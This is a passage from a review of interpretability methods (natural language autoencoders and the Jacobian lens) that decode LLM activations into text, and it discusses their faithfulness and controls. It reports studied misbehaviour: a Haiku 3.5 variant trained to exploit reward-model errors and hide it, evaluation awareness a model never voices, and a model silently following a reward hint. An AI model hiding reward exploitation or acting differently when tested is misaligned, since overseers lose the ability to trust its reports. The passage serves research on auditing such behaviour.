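A more direct approach is to produce the text from the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that they developed at Anthropic. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, learns to reconstruct an activation, but its intermediate form is English text. It works in four steps:

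1. The researchers record an activation h at one token position and one layer of the model under study, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer, a complete copy of the model, receives h in place of a token's embedding, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It writes a few short paragraphs, z.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model that ends at the chosen layer, reads only z. A learned linear map and a constant turn its last activation into an estimate of h.
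4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring the estimate closer to h. It also rewards the verbalizer, through reinforcement learning, for descriptions that lead to good estimates.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − estimate‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

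The score does not require the text to be readable or true. Early attempts that started from plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on example descriptions. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to write these guesses and the reconstructor to read them, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning began. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to its initial style. This preparation makes the descriptions fluent whether or not they are accurate.

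The verbalizer and reconstructor might still have developed a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor uses does not depend on the exact wording.

The researchers present NLAs as a way to generate hypotheses, which they check by other means. For instance, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that it treated the user as a Russian speaker. The team looked for a cause in the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language.

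They also tested some descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two estimates, Δ, to the model's activation:

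h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some completions were odd. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the estimate from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked in Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme. The description could thus be used to find a direction that influences the rhyme, but the reconstructed activation could not always replace the real one.

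In another experiment, the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and did not mention the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, and the resulting change to the activation produced more odd answers than a random vector did. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme result because the edit did not simply insert the new answer.

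Individual claims in text decoded from activations are often false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens. These figures cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can check, and the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning is unknown.

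### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the score tests the wrong property. To reconstruct an activation, a description has to distinguish it from other activations, but it does not have to be correct about what the activation does. Their example is a description with two claims, that an activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only as far as the new words change the reconstruction.

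Šekrst and Geld apply this to the "Texas" features in Haiku. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first hints at how Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each phrase, the two would score equally. They acknowledge that real activations contain more than that, so the scores would differ in practice, though not because one phrase explains more than the other.

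There is some evidence of such a gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar autoencoder by Chalnev. Its descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with two NLAs trained on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. One had an ordinary warm start. The other's warm start used false statements that Claude wrote in relation to each text, so its verbalizer first learned to produce false statements. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many claims in the descriptions were true of the text.

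| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although nearly everything it wrote was false. Reinforcement learning also made the first NLA less truthful while improving its score. These results go further than Šekrst and Geld's argument, which assumes that the identifying part of a description is roughly correct. A reconstructor can learn to reconstruct activations even from false statements, as long as the statements vary regularly with the activation.

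The false descriptions still contained some truth. They nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly and tended to stay on topic. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment used one fairly small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration. The larger Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims but had an FVE of only 0.61, which is a reason not to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

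In a companion experiment that limits the objection, the investigators appended a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to all of Claude's guesses. The sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 training steps, probably because the descriptions had a length limit and a sentence that is always the same takes up space without adding information. When training constrains length, text that doesn't help the reconstructor tends to disappear. But a false explanation can survive if its wording helps to identify the activation.

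Šekrst and Geld answer the editing experiments by arguing that the word "mouse" leads the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, and the model's behaviour shows what that region does. The evidence for the description then comes from the intervention, not from the FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would probably agree, since they support each of their case studies with an independent method. The dispute is mainly about cases where no such method is available.

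Their most important example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

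Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way. The experiments show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't show that this state is a belief about being tested. To distinguish the two readings, researchers would have to vary how artificial a prompt looks independently of whether the model has reason to think it is a test.

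### Reconstruction and usefulness can part ways

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured what NLAs for Qwen3-8B reveal at different stages of training. Results on all their tests improved greatly during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at naming the technique behind a mathematical answer and at revealing when a book was written, although reconstruction continued to improve. Information that helps an auditor may add little to the reconstruction of an activation, in which case the verbalizer uses the space for something else.

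One of their tests is a new version of the planted-hint test. The researchers give Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, they remove the square and ask again, which shows whether the hint caused the error. A second language model then judges from the NLA's description at the last square whether the hint influenced Qwen's answer.

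Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set-up, based on the study by Chen and colleagues, to check whether descriptions include a fact about the prompt, namely whether the marks point to correct or wrong answers. Bazzani and Mossing ask what the model would have done without the hint, so their test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Performance on this test did not improve after the first 100 steps, or when they gave the NLA more layers and positions of activations. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do under other conditions. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other activation-based tools predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than a reader of the transcript.

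Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding truth directly, by continuing training for 50 steps with a language model that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The claims became much more accurate, but the verbalizer lost some sensitivity to concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations. Applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. Such a reward covers only claims that someone can check against the text, so it cannot teach the verbalizer what an activation does.

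### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a different kind of readout. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it finds the concepts that an activation is "poised to verbalize" by measuring the activation's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts. It uses the Jacobian of the output scores with respect to the activation.

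For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, 1.5 and 0.2. Averaged over many contexts, the score for "France" rises by 2 for each unit of the first number and does not depend on the second. The score for "Texas" rises by 0.5 for each unit of the first and by 1 for each unit of the second. The activation then gives "France" a score of 2 × 1.5 = 3 and "Texas" a score of 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.95, so "France" is the better reading.

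An NLA's verbalizer is a language model that has learned to write plausible paragraphs, and it may fill gaps with guesses. The lens has no trained verbalizer and takes its rates from the model under study. A high score also has a definite meaning, which is that activity of this kind tends to make the word more likely later. However, the lens's output is much less expressive. For example, "France" alone does not indicate whether the model is about to name a capital or a currency.

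Like other gradient methods, the lens describes only the effects of small changes, and its averages can hide effects that depend on context. If a direction raises the score for a word by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average is 0 and the lens misses the effect. The lens is also designed to find only concepts that the model tends to put into words, so it may miss mechanisms with no verbal counterpart.

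The researchers call the representations that the lens picks out the J-space. Anthropic's summary, *global workspace*, reports that once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally, with correct grammar and simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls "higher-order cognitive functions". The J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations, so the amount removed is unlikely to explain this loss by itself. Blocking the whole space supports a claim about the space, but a claim about a particular word such as "France" needs its own test. If Claude uses "France" to recall all three facts, replacing it with another country should change the capital, currency and continent together.

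### Separating the activation from the decoder's guesswork

A decoded description can be correct even if it doesn't depend on the activation. The verbalizer can guess from the many things it has learned about language, and possibly about the model under study, so each of these sources needs its own control.

The simplest control gives another language model the transcript instead of the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that this model would do well on all five tasks they used to track NLA training, so good results on those tasks can help rank NLAs but do not show that NLAs are necessary. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that access to activations can give an advantage only when the activations contain something the input does not, such as a secret learned in fine-tuning.

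Bazzani and Mossing made this comparison in one of their tests, asking Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few random activations than from the document itself. The verbalizer received only activations, so the information must have come through them. But the verbalizer may have combined several clues into a conclusion that Qwen had not drawn.

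A second control changes the activation and keeps everything else the same. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this for a method that ranks a fixed list of candidate phrases. If the ranking stays the same after the swap, it reflects the candidates or the reader's biases. With an NLA, an investigator can feed the verbalizer activations from unrelated texts and count how often its output still contains the claim.

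This matters for Anthropic's most impressive result, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained it to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it did so. It had learned about those errors from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Automated investigators equipped with an NLA found the root cause without access to the training data, and the NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so its own weights contained traces of the documents. One test would be to give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it mentioned the study just as often, the mentions would come from its own weights.

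Omissions also need a control, because a missing claim is informative only if the NLA would probably have reported the concept had it been present. An NLA trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an investigator who used only that NLA could have missed the underlying aim. Bazzani and Mossing check sensitivity by adding known concepts to the activations at layer 12 and counting how often the descriptions mention them. Their basic NLA mentioned the added concepts more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

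Šekrst and Geld propose testing claims about what an activation does one clause at a time. The investigator rewrites a clause and compares the reconstructions from before and after the change. If they are the same, the FVE gives the clause no support. If they differ, the investigator adds the difference to the model's activation and checks whether the behaviour changes as the clause predicts, preferably with a random vector of equal size as a control. Šekrst and Geld would report these claims separately from words that only identify the activation, and label them as hypotheses until they pass the test. The claim that Haiku carries a 1 when it adds 36 and 59 would have to predict, for example, that removing the carried 1 changes the answer from 95 to 85.
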